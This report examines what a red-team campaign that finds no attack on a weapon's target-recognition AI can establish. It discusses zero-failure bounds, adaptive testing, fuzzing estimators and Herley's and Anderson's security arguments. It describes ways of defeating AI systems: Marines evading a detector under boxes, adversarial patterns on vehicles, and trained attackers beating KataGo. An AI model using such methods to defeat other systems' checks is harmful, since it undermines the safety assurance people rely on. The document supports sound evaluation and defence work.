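# What Can Be Claimed When a Red Team Finds No Attack on a Weapon's AI

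## What a red-team campaign on a weapon's AI tests and records

A red team attacks a system as an enemy would, to find its weaknesses before it is used. The practice is well established for computer networks, and armed forces have begun to extend it to the artificial intelligence (AI) inside weapons. In *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, borrows a definition from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, under which a red team improves security "by demonstrating the impacts of successful attacks". A team that defeats the system can demonstrate those impacts, but an official deciding whether to accept the weapon has a harder decision when the team attacks for weeks and defeats nothing.

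In this report, a campaign is one organised red-team effort against one version of a system, with stated people, access, time and rules. An attempt is a single try at an attack within a campaign. A break is an attack that meets the campaign's written definition of success, and a clean campaign is one that ends without a break.

### The recogniser and the decision to accept it

The example AI component here is a target recogniser. A camera or infrared sensor on a drone feeds images to software that marks objects in them and labels each one (tank, lorry, person), usually with a confidence score. On some weapons an operator then looks at the marked object and decides whether to fire, while on others the drone steers towards it unaided. Either way, the recogniser can miss a real target or raise a false alarm over something harmless.

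Engineers build a tank recogniser with machine learning rather than by writing rules for what a tank looks like. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes machine learning as letting a model learn a procedure from many examples, with corrections for wrong outputs. The result is a long list of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of them, and an inspector generally cannot tell what they mean by reading them, so testers learn what the recogniser does mostly by running it.

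An enemy can also interfere with parts of the system other than the model. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a set of slides by a DARPA programme manager, marks eight points of attack on a typical system. An enemy might stage scenes so that the other side collects misleading training data, tamper with a sensor or data feed, alter the model, or put a printed pattern on a vehicle to disrupt recognition. A campaign that tries only printed patterns leaves the other routes untested.

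An acceptance decision is the official decision to put a weapon, or a new version of its software, into service. In the United States it comes after two main rounds of testing. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), from Congress's audit office, distinguishes developmental testing, which gives feedback on the design, from operational testing, in which the government judges whether the system is effective and suitable under realistic conditions. For the Air Force, the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes a master plan that sets thresholds, evaluation criteria and decision points in advance. A system that passes operational testing can go to operational units, and one that fails goes back to developmental testing.

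This machinery suits evidence in the form of a number that can be compared with a threshold. A red team's report rarely takes that form, yet US policy on autonomous weapons requires evidence about what enemies might do. According to the Department of Defense's summary of the policy, before formal development of such a weapon begins, reviewers must check that plans exist to establish its reliability under realistic conditions, "including possible adversarial action". The testing must be sufficient given the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. A further review before fielding checks that the testing was adequate and complete. The officials who weigh this evidence may also have less help than before. GAO notes that in May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered staff cuts at the office that oversees operational testing, and that a November memorandum called for less test oversight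 across the department.

### Drawing cases and hunting for a defeat

In a reliability test, testers draw, say, 1,000 images at random from the conditions in which the drone will fly, run the recogniser on each and count the errors. Because the draw is random, the error rate in the sample estimates the error rate in use. Even if the recogniser makes no errors, a short formula gives an upper limit on that rate. For such tests, the US Department of Defense's binding manual on operational testing, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), calls for an independent test dataset that shares no examples with the training data and that the developers never see. The dataset must also contain examples unlike those in training.

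An enemy looks for an arrangement of paint, netting and angle that makes the recogniser miss a tank, and he can use the result of each attempt to choose the next. If a strip of tape on the turret lowers the confidence score from 0.9 to 0.7, his next attempt starts with the tape in place. This is called adaptive search, and a good red team works the same way. Its 2,000 attempts differ from 2,000 random images because how soon they produce a break depends on the searchers as well as on the system.

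The two kinds of test were more alike for older weapons, because engineers knew roughly where to expect problems. The Department of Defense gives the example of aircraft and shells, whose performance changes abruptly near the speed of sound, as physics predicts. A small change in input can also abruptly change a machine-learning model's output, but in most cases no theory predicts where this will happen. Failures may be scattered across the whole range of conditions instead of clustering at its edges.

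That undermines a standard method called design of experiments, in which testers choose a spread of conditions, measure performance at each, and interpolate between them. If the recogniser finds the tank at 500 metres and at 1,000, they infer that it will find it at 750. This inference holds only if the response is continuous and the variation at the measured points can bound the errors, and a learned model may satisfy neither condition. The Department of Defense therefore tells its testers to expect two separate characterisations. Designed experiments may be enough to measure average performance, but finding the worst case requires "sequential red-teaming techniques" that look for failures between the planned test points. The department adds that the automated tools for this kind of search all assume an accredited simulation of the test environment. If the simulation differs from the field,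 the results may not hold there.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

An early DARPA prototype illustrates the difference. DARPA's *Squad X* describes a programme to design, develop and validate prototypes of autonomous systems that would make infantry squads more aware of their surroundings. One task was to detect people approaching the squad. The defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts a trial of the prototype in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, relying on Phil Root of DARPA, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story. For six days a squad of Marines walked about in front of the system to supply it with data. On the seventh day Root set up a game that any Marine could win by reaching the robot and touching it undetected.

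Eight Marines tried to approach the system undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two approached under a cardboard box, and another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him. The system had learned to recognise people walking, and none of these Marines looked like that. Scharre calls this problem distributional shift, meaning that the model received inputs unlike its training data.

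The system might well have passed a reliability test on fresh images from the first six days, since those images would have shown more Marines walking. The seventh day's trial required behavior unlike that in the images, and people with no special equipment came up with it within a day. If the eight had simply walked or crawled towards the robot and it had detected every one, the trial would have found no attack, but anyone who thought of using a box could still have fooled the same system.

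This is an old anecdote from one participant, and the retelling doesn't include the system's false-alarm rate or its success rate against people walking normally. The trial's date is also uncertain. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) reports a field test with Marines at Twentynine Palms, California, which dates the programme but not necessarily this trial. Scharre told Task & Purpose, in a story published in January 2023, that the result did not indicate what AI could do by then, so it is no evidence about a recogniser that an official has to accept in 2026.

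### American practice in 2025 and 2026

US policy and guidance now call for adversarial testing of military AI, though with varying force. GAO distinguishes policy, which sets requirements for programmes, from guidance, which is generally optional. The 2025 guidebook is guidance, as is its companion for autonomous systems, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which lists adversarial testing among its methods. The 2024 manual is policy, and it names robustness against adversarial inputs as one measure of a model's performance. However, it states only that testing "may include" tracking a model's performance under adversarial attack. It also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, until test procedures for them mature.

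The guidebook treats adversarial search as a way to find and describe failures. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), by a National Academies committee, describes a second use, which is checking a system against threats that red teaming has already uncovered. Each successful attack then becomes a test case for the next version. A campaign that finds no attack supplies no such case, so neither use gives the official much guidance about it.

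In the introduction to the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, acting head Carroll Quade asks for test ranges that can imitate AI-enabled threats. He wants testers to find cyber vulnerabilities early, while they are cheap to fix, and to confirm that weapons are resilient against the threats they are likely to meet in combat. Quade is writing about testing in general, and he still backs designed experiments and statistical analysis as the way to quantify risk. His two aims differ, since a search for vulnerabilities succeeds when something breaks. An official would like a campaign that finds no attack to confirm resilience, but whether it can is disputed.

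DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme aims to build a model red team that can assess AI-enabled ground vehicles and aircraft in the settings where soldiers would use them. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers have mostly tried their attacks in simulation or under well-controlled physical conditions, and the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Bastian reports that in March 2025 the department had no testing ground for AI red teams and no adequate tools for them, and that none of its organisations had proper guidelines for certifying or accrediting such a team.

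SABER's plan has two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle, and in the second it tries to make a drone fail its mission. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the experiments will include white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box access. In common usage, a white-box attacker can inspect the model's weights, a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and watch outputs, and a gray-box attacker has an intermediate level of access. DARPA used "hidden-box" in answering a bidder who asked about "no box", so it presumably means that the attacker cannot even query the system beforehand.

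The programme scores its red team with a formula:

R = 1 / (w₁P + w₂T + w₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without attack, T is the normalised time taken to produce the effect, C is the normalised cost, and the three weights add up to one. An attack that halves the vehicle's speed gives P = 0.5. With T = 0.4, C = 0.3 and equal weights, R comes to 2.5. (For the drone, Bastian's slides put the mission failure rate over the success rate, so that a better attack would lower R. This looks like a slip.)

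The formula suits campaigns in which the team finds an attack. In a clean campaign, P is 1, and T, the time taken to produce an effect, has no value because no effect occurred. Scorers could enter the maximum of 1 for T and C, but R would then be 1 whether the team had tried for a day or a year. The score would omit the length of the search, which is most of what there is to report from a clean campaign.

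No results from the exercises appear to be public as of early October 2026. DARPA had told bidders to plan for a start in early November 2025, but its notice of a $3,888,370 award to BAE Systems, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), is dated 1 February 2026. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million award in May and described field tests as future work. The first exercise follows four months of preparation, according to SIGNAL Media's interview with Bastian, *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. If the programme began with the BAE award, that exercise should finish early in 2027.

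### What the record must hold

There are no accredited red teams and no published campaigns to copy, so much depends on what a team writes down. The last column below shows an invented campaign, which is the running example. Eight testers spend ten weeks on a drone's target recogniser, log 2,000 attempts and find no break.

| Item | What the record should cover | The invented campaign |
|---|---|---|
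| Team skill | Training, and breaks found in earlier campaigns | Eight professional testers with past breaks on image-recognition software |
| Access | Weights, training data, hardware, freedom to run trials | The deployed unit and free use of it, without the model's weights |
| Effort | Working hours, computing, equipment | 3,200 hours (eight people, ten weeks, 40 hours a week) |
| Tools | Software and physical materials | Attack software, printed patterns, paint, netting |
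| Rules | Routes of attack in and out of bounds | Anything outside the drone; no jamming, no tampering with its computers or training data |
| System version | Software build, hardware, settings | One frozen build on one type of drone |
| Definition of a break | A written test of success, fixed in advance | The recogniser misses a vehicle that it reports without interference, and misses it again on a repeat |

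The red team's skill comes first because it largely determines the campaign's detection power, the probability that it would find a break if the system had a weakness of the kind sought. Without an accreditation scheme, past breaks on comparable systems are probably the best available sign of skill, and a job title is a poor substitute.

The entry for access needs more than a one-word label. The eight testers cannot read the weights, so they are near the black-box end, but they have the unit on their bench and can test it as often as they like. An enemy who has only watched the drone fly overhead has much less access, and one who has stolen the model files has more.

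Effort means the working hours and, where relevant, the computing and equipment that the team uses to look for a break. Each SABER experiment lasts at least seven days on site, but contractors develop attacks at their own premises between events, so counting only days on the range would leave out much of the work. DARPA sets no limit on computing in advance but measures it as part of the red team's effectiveness, and an acceptance file could include the same measurement. The 3,200 hours here include preparation and average 1.6 hours per attempt. The log should also show the order and result of each attempt, because in an adaptive search every attempt depends on the ones before it.

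A campaign's rules can determine its result. SABER counts only effects on the AI, so a conventional cyber attack with a conventional cyber effect is outside its scope, even if it does great damage. In the invented campaign, nobody may touch the training data, so finding no attack is not evidence about an enemy who could. The record should also identify the version of the software that runs on the drone. Updates are one reason, and another is that developers often compress or convert a model to fit a particular platform, so it may behave differently from the model they trained. The Department of Defense tells evaluators to consider the effects of these changes.

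A break must be defined before the first attempt, or the team and the developer can argue afterwards about whether a recogniser that lost a tank for half a second had failed. A loose definition produces breaks that no commander would care about, and a strict one makes it easy for a campaign to find none.

With all seven entries filled in, the official can make a conditional claim, one that holds only for the stated attacker, access, effort, software version and period. For the invented campaign, the claim is that eight testers of this skill, who had the unit but not its weights, worked on this build for 3,200 hours under these rules and found no break. The official does not know the time to first break, meaning the effort a team spends before its first success. He knows only that it exceeds 3,200 hours for this team.

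## First view: finding no attack puts a bound on the failure rate

An official who has to compare evidence with a threshold wants a number from a campaign that finds no attack, and there is a standard way to get one. The method counts each of the invented campaign's 2,000 attempts as a trial. None produced a break, and a long run of trials without a failure limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be. Testers already use this calculation for random images, so a red team's report would fit into the existing acceptance process.

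### The bound after n clean trials

Suppose that the recogniser fails on a proportion p of all cases, and that testers draw n cases at random. The chance that it handles one case correctly is 1 − p. If the draws are independent, the chance that it handles all n correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

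(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 2,000 the bound is 0.15%. When p is small, the formula simplifies to p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. This approximation also gives 0.15% for n = 2,000.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to sets of harmful prompts for language models. If a model gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts, the bound is 0.57%, and for 2,100 prompts it is 0.14%. Ruling out rarer failures takes more trials. If the true failure rate is 1%, it takes 299 trials to bring the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. A true rate of 0.1% requires about 3,000 trials, and 0.01% about 30,000.

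The 95% means that if the failure rate were above 0.15%, fewer than one such test in twenty would find no failures. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.15%, which would also depend on how good the official thought the recogniser was before the test.

Even so, the method has advantages. It requires no theory of why the recogniser fails, and the official can work out how many trials are needed before testing starts. Kaur defends it against critics who regard safety benchmarks as close to worthless, and adds that laboratories could publish these bounds at no cost. That defence seems right for a reliability test on random images. But the derivation assumes that trials are independent and share one failure rate, and a red team that learns from its attempts deliberately violates this assumption.

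### When the tester chooses the next case

Classical statistical tests require the tester to fix the sample and the stopping point in advance. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that people who test AI systems often do neither. They look at perhaps 10 to 50 cases, choose each based on earlier results, and stop when they have seen enough. A tester who keeps running a conventional significance test as results come in, and stops only when the result is significant, will eventually reject even a true hypothesis.

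Zhou and colleagues instead treat the test as a series of bets. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and, before each case, bets on how the system will do. The odds are set so that, if the hypothesis is true, the stake does not grow on average, no matter how the tester picks the cases or when the tester stops. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A tester who rejects the hypothesis when the stake reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% risk of rejecting a true hypothesis.

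They apply this to two hypotheses. The first is that the system has no failure mode. They define a failure mode as a group of cases that makes up at least a set share of all cases and on which the system's average score falls below a target. If the tester rejects this hypothesis, the system has a weakness. The second is that the tester's own strategy will settle on such a group within a budget of m cases. If the tester rejects that one, the system has passed this particular audit.

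Suppose a recogniser has a target of 90% correct. Once the budget has run out, the tester bets that accuracy on the cases now under attack is 95%. Each correct answer multiplies the stake by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056, and each mistake halves it. Fifty-six correct answers in a row raise the stake from 1 to more than 20. A tester who bets on perfect accuracy needs only 29 correct answers in a row, but a single mistake loses the whole stake. This second bet is equivalent to the zero-failure bound, because 29 multiplications by 1/0.9 exceed 20 exactly when 0.9²⁹ is below 0.05.

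So the arithmetic of the bound still holds when the team chooses its attempts adaptively and when it stops early, which is the best support for the first view. With independent random draws, 2,000 clean trials rule out a failure rate above 0.15% for the recogniser. With adaptive attempts, they rule out only that every attempt, given what the team knew at that point, had at least a 0.15% chance of a break. This bound describes the attempts the team made, so a team with no idea where to look could also record 2,000 clean trials against a recogniser with a serious weakness.

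Zhou and colleagues can infer "has no failure mode" from "passed this audit" only under further assumptions. The tester must be consistent, meaning that if a failure mode exists, the search will eventually home in on it. Even then, the two claims are exactly equivalent only as the budget grows without limit, and they prove that no test of "has no failure mode" can have useful power before the budget runs out. Their method also assumes that the tester picks a group and then draws a case from it at random, while a red team usually builds a particular arrangement of tape and netting because it expects that one to work.

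The most restrictive assumption for weapons is the minimum size of a failure mode, which was 5% of all cases in the experiments. Vehicles with a particular strip of tape on the turret make up far less than 5% of anything a drone is likely to see, so a recogniser could miss all of them and still have no failure mode by this definition. A tester can set a smaller minimum, but Zhou and colleagues advise a larger budget for rarer failure modes.

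Their experiments also include a flawed system that passes a weak audit. They simulated an AI system that did worse on some of the chemistry in a set of hard science questions, and repeated each test 100 times. A tester who knew where the flaw was could demonstrate it in 15 to 25 questions. Testers who sampled by a plan fixed in advance often missed it, and the procedure correctly recorded a pass. The paper warns that readers could mistake such a pass for robustness. In a second experiment, on software that extracts social information from clinical notes, an adaptive tester learned to concentrate on the categories where the software was least accurate. These categories were large and the software often got them wrong, so the tester had many early failures to learn from, whereas a red team that finds no attack has none.

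### A search that improves as it goes

Software testers have worked for years on a similar problem with fuzzers, programs that feed another program huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. The simplest kind, a blackbox fuzzer, generates inputs without using the results of earlier ones. A greybox fuzzer keeps any input that reached a new part of the program's code and makes variations on it, much as a red team keeps the tape that lowered the confidence score. When a fuzzer has run for days without a crash, the engineer wants to know the residual risk, the probability that the next input would reveal an error.

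The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains how to estimate the risk left after blackbox fuzzing, with a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking. The engineer counts the branches of the code that exactly one input has reached and divides by the number of inputs. If 50 branches were each reached by only one of a million inputs, the chance that the next input reaches a new branch is about 50 in a million. Many branches reached only once suggest that many more remain unreached, so the estimate is informative even when nothing has crashed.

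Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, tested whether estimators of this kind still work when the search is adaptive, and found that the blackbox estimators systematically and substantially underestimate the true risk. An engineer who stops when the estimate falls below the allowed level "is vastly misled", they write, and might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach that level. They call the cause adaptive bias. The probability of finding a specific error rises during the campaign because each promising input brings the next ones closer to the error, so early inputs are a poor guide to later ones.

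This applies to the 2,000 attempts too. If the team spent its first eight weeks learning how the recogniser responds to paint and netting, attempt 2,001 may be far more likely to succeed than attempt 1 was. An average over the whole log would not show this difference.

Böhme's earlier *STADS* (2018) reported that the bias was large at the start of a campaign and shrank as discoveries slowed down. A long log in which nothing new has turned up for weeks is therefore better evidence than a short one in which the team was still making progress. In *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme noted that ecologists, who also search hardest where they have already found something, have ways of correcting for this, and proposed that software testers develop their own. Lee, Tantithamthavorn, Böhme and a colleague later developed a correction for predictions of how fast a greybox campaign will reach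 new code. Their method had at most a tenth of the existing method's error on four of the five programs they tried.

Recent work suggests that an uncorrected estimate can overstate the risk as well as understate it, so adding a safety margin would not always correct the error. In April 2026, Lee and Böhme reported in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* that a tester using a standard estimator would run about seven times longer before concluding it was safe to stop than a tester using their method. They attribute this to the standard estimator treating parts of a program as separate when they depend on one another, which makes it overestimate the risk.

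Not everyone accepts that such estimates are possible. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) considers a fuzzer that runs for 300 hours and finds no vulnerabilities, and concludes that it is unclear how many one should then believe remain. An ecologist can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching two samples and counting the fish that appear in both, but with software it is hard to tell whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and the two samples are not independent.

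Recognisers are probably a harder case than ordinary programs. The corrections used in fuzzing rely on counting which parts of the code each input reaches, and a neural network runs almost the same instructions on every image. Without some substitute for that count, a statistician can infer much less from a red team's log of failed attempts.

### The tester's cases and the enemy's choice

Even a perfect correction for adaptive bias would not settle which cases the failure rate refers to. Every failure rate is measured over some mix of cases. In a reliability test that mix is meant to match real use, but in a red-team campaign it is whatever the team happened to try, perhaps 900 attempts with printed patterns, 700 with paint and 400 with netting.

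Kaur gives an example in which all the failures lie in one region of possible cases. The tester's mix may include almost no cases from that region, while nearly all the cases in use come from it. The tester then finds no failures and gets a tight bound, but the system fails nearly every time in use. Kaur concludes that unless something links the two mixes, a clean result on one puts no upper limit on the failure rate in the other.

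Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a language model's attack success rate, the share of attacks that work, estimates a quantity that is defined only once someone has stated what counts as success, which attacks are in scope, and how often each kind occurs. If one red team tried only paint and another tried only netting, both could report a bound of 0.15% for the same recogniser, but the bounds would apply to different failure rates.

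An enemy also has no reason to keep to a mix of cases. A weakness might cover one case in a million, such as one pattern of stripes at one range of angles. A run of 2,000 random cases would miss it 99.8% of the time, and it would take about three million cases to have a 95% chance of hitting it once. But an enemy who finds the pattern by any means can paint it on every tank. When those tanks approach from the right angle, the failure rate rises from one in a million to nearly 100%, although the recogniser has not changed.

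### Go programs with a clean record

This has happened to programs that play Go, a board game in which two players place stones and capture each other's by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They could run a copy of it and feed its network any position, but they could not read its weights. The eight testers have roughly the same access to the drone. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, by having it play against a frozen copy and learn only from its own moves.

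Their first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead). It won by tricking KataGo into passing when it should have played on, which ended the game early. The researchers then patched KataGo to prevent that mistake, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. At this point the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the attacker's chance of winning.

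They then trained a new attacker against the patched version. The attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It also won 1,007 of 1,052 games, or 95.7%, when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much better than any human. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The 0.3% was a correct bound on how often the first attacker would win, but it did not apply to the second attacker, which used a different method. The second attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically rates its own chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture. The attacker otherwise plays poorly, and human amateurs beat it.

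KataGo had also passed a much longer informal test. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses. But after the attack was found, a Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without a computer's help. The years of ordinary play were very weak evidence about what a directed search would find.

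KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained the ring. By May 2023 the old attacker won none of 50 games against a new version, so the formula gives a bound of 5.8% on its win rate. Wang and colleagues then increased the attacker's training by about half, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same version, even though KataGo was searching far more positions per move than in the earlier test.

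Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) later tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's own, which by then included over twice as much training on ring positions. A new attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games with a trick unrelated to rings, and another beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo trained against it. The final version beat every earlier attacker, but a new one won 81% of games using less than 5% of the defender's computing. For the third, they switched the program to a different type of neural network, and it still lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker.

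The fresh attacker in the nine-round experiment won only 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and the defences generally made attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues also found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, so a defended program can have a perfect record against the old attackers and still lose to a new one. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, and later ones may be harder to beat.

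Attackers have an easier task in Go than in war. The researchers could easily play huge numbers of games against an opponent that never changed, whereas an enemy who wants to fool a drone has to put something on a real vehicle. The experiments therefore do not show that a given recogniser has a weakness of this kind, but they do show that a bound on past attackers cannot be assumed to hold for future ones.

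### Counting campaigns instead of attempts

Evaluators can apply the zero-failure formula to a red team honestly by changing what counts as a trial. Kaur argues that an expert who issues a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last, "has run one trial, not a hundred". An independent trial requires a different operator to start from the beginning, with nothing carried over from the first run. Kaur thinks counting adaptive probes as separate trials is the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the formula in their own favour.

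When each campaign counts as one trial, p is the probability that a campaign of the stated kind finds a break. There is one invented campaign, so n = 1 and the formula gives 1 − 0.05, or 95%. The official can say with 95% confidence that the chance of a break in such a campaign is at most 95%, which is too weak a bound to be useful. More campaigns that find no break lower the bound slowly.

| Independent clean campaigns | Upper bound on the chance that one more finds a break | Hours at 3,200 per campaign |
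|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3,200 |
| 2 | 78% | 6,400 |
| 5 | 45% | 16,000 |
| 10 | 26% | 32,000 |
| 29 | 9.8% | 92,800 |
| 59 | 4.95% | 188,800 |

Getting the bound on the failure rate below 5% takes 59 campaigns against the same build, none of which finds an attack. One team running them in sequence would need more than eleven years, and the build would no longer be flying by then.

Ten weeks of skilled work count for no more than one trial, because making a campaign longer does not supply more independent results. *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026) includes a proof of the same point for fuzzing. The statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent campaigns, and the length of each campaign affects only the bias. A ten-week campaign is still worth more than a ten-minute one because it has more detection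 power, which Kaur accounts for with a separate measure of how much evidence a campaign carries.

An official might try to get more trials out of the same budget by separating the eight testers and forbidding them to compare notes. If all eight find nothing, the bound drops from 95% to 31%. However, it drops because each trial is now a weaker search, by one person working alone for 400 hours, and an enemy is unlikely to work that way.

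Real campaigns are also less independent than the table assumes. Red teams read the same papers, use much of the same attack software and often have similar training, so if one team overlooks a weakness, others probably will too. Kaur gives the standard correction for such clustering, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a cluster and ρ measures how similar the results within a cluster are. If all 59 teams form one cluster and ρ is only 0.1, the divisor is 6.8, and 59 campaigns are worth about nine independent ones. Kaur treats this as an approximation, but the table clearly overstates how much evidence such campaigns provide.

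### Testing a fixed catalogue of attacks

The bound does work for attacks that testers have already written down. Suppose testers have a catalogue of 40 patterns, each of which fooled at least one other recogniser in earlier campaigns. They can fix the patterns and the sampling plan in advance, then apply the patterns to vehicles at random angles, distances and light levels. No trial's design depends on the results of earlier trials, so the trials can be independent.

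The bound also depends on how the enemy chooses a pattern. If testers spread 2,000 clean trials evenly over the 40 patterns, the bound of 0.15% applies to a pattern picked at random from the catalogue. An enemy would use the best one, and each pattern has had only 50 trials, so the bound for that enemy is 5.8%. Lowering it to 0.15% takes 2,000 trials for every pattern, or 80,000 in all, which is practical only in simulation. The result would then cover an enemy who reuses a pattern from the catalogue in conditions like those tested, provided that the simulation matches the field. It would give no bound for an enemy who designs a new pattern.

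## Second view: finding no attack shows only that one team failed

The sceptics treat an enemy who designs a new pattern as the normal case. They think an official may report only the campaign record, which is that eight testers worked on one build for 3,200 hours and found no break. After that work, the official still doesn't know whether the recogniser has a weakness.

### What an observation can settle

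Cormac Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because an attack may still come. Herley has used a six-character, lower-case password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record doesn't prove that the password is secure, nor does it disprove the claim that an attacker will guess it one day.

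Herley worries more about claims that nobody can refute. A single break would refute the claim that the recogniser is secure, but no number of campaigns that find no attack can refute the claim that it is insecure. Nobody can refute a claim that a defence is necessary either. Suppose an adviser says that no recogniser is secure without a second, infrared camera. To refute him, someone would have to produce a secure recogniser without one, and nobody can observe that a recogniser is secure. Defences therefore accumulate, because a new attack can justify adding a measure but no evidence can justify removing one.

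If a developer adds a defence and red teams find no attack on either the old build or the new one, comparing the builds doesn't show whether the defence works. It may be worthless, or nobody may have needed it yet. Herley likens this to ships with and without lifeboats, whose passengers have the same experience unless a ship sinks.

This argument confirms the sceptics' point that no clean campaign proves a recogniser secure. But it also counts against an official who answers every clean campaign with "there may still be a weakness", because no evidence could change that position, which Herley regards as a fault. He recommends stating the conditions and the period under which a claim could turn out false. The conditions must be definite, because someone defending a claim about "a sufficiently motivated attacker" can always reply that the attackers so far lacked motivation.

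By that standard, "these eight testers, with the unit but not its weights, will break this build within 3,200 hours" is a good claim, and the invented campaign refuted it. A campaign that finds no attack therefore establishes something, though less than the official would like.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) applies a similar idea to security claims. Karl Popper held that scientific theories improve when counterexamples refute them, and Imre Lakatos argued the same for mathematical theorems. The paper proposes that security claims should evolve in the same way. An official who followed it would keep a claim about the recogniser until someone fooled the system, then narrow or replace the claim. In the meantime, he would not know how far to trust it.

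### Paddy and Brian

Ross Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, explains why a defender's large search for flaws may protect a system poorly against an attacker's small one. He imagines that Windows 2000 contains 1 million bugs, and that a tester needs 1 billion hours on average to find any particular one. A tester would then find a bug every 1,000 hours on average.

In Anderson's example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to get a list of informers. He has a day job, so he tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds one bug. Brian has to find that bug first. He has the source code, dozens of PhDs and control of the commercial evaluation laboratories, and he can do 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

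Brian should find 10,000 bugs in a year, or 1% of the total, so the chance that he has found Paddy's bug is about 1%. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would require 100,000,000 hours. The error makes his argument look weaker than it is.) At this rate Brian would need about 69 years to have an even chance of finding any particular bug. After ten years Paddy has about ten bugs, and Brian probably knows of only one of them.

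In Anderson's example, Brian, the defender, has 10,000 times as many hours as Paddy, the attacker, but still loses because Paddy can use any bug and Brian has to find that same one. Anderson allows that perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy then needs 100 volunteers, or a grey market in which attackers trade information, but this is still far less effort than the defence needs.

A red team testing a weapon is in Brian's position but has much less time. Suppose the invented recogniser had 10,000 usable weaknesses, each as hard to find as Anderson's bugs. In 3,200 hours the eight testers would find 0.032 of them on average, so about 97% of such campaigns would end without finding any. An enemy who spent 100,000 hours would find one on average, and would have a 63% chance of finding at least one.

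These figures are illustrative, and the model is crude. It treats every bug as equally hard to find and every tester as searching at random, but a good red team searches where weaknesses are likely. Anderson also says that the attacker's advantage lasts only while there are enough separate weaknesses "to do statistics". The advantage could end if one repair removed thousands of them, as a new compiler could remove a whole class of programming errors, or if engineers made the security-critical part of the system small enough to search thoroughly. Both look difficult for a recogniser. Its behaviour is spread over all its weights, and nobody knows how many separate weaknesses a typical one has. The Go researchers kept finding new weaknesses after each round of repairs, which suggests that one repair may not be enough.

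### Results as evidence about the search

Some AI researchers now interpret red-team results in much the same way. Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026), in *The Illusion of Evaluation*, write from experience at Microsoft about assistants that can use tools, send email or change files. They argue that the failure rate in an adversarial test depends on the attacker's knowledge, ability, strategy and budget. Since attackers adapt, no finite set of tests covers everything they might try, and a red team's results are "evidence about the tested search process".

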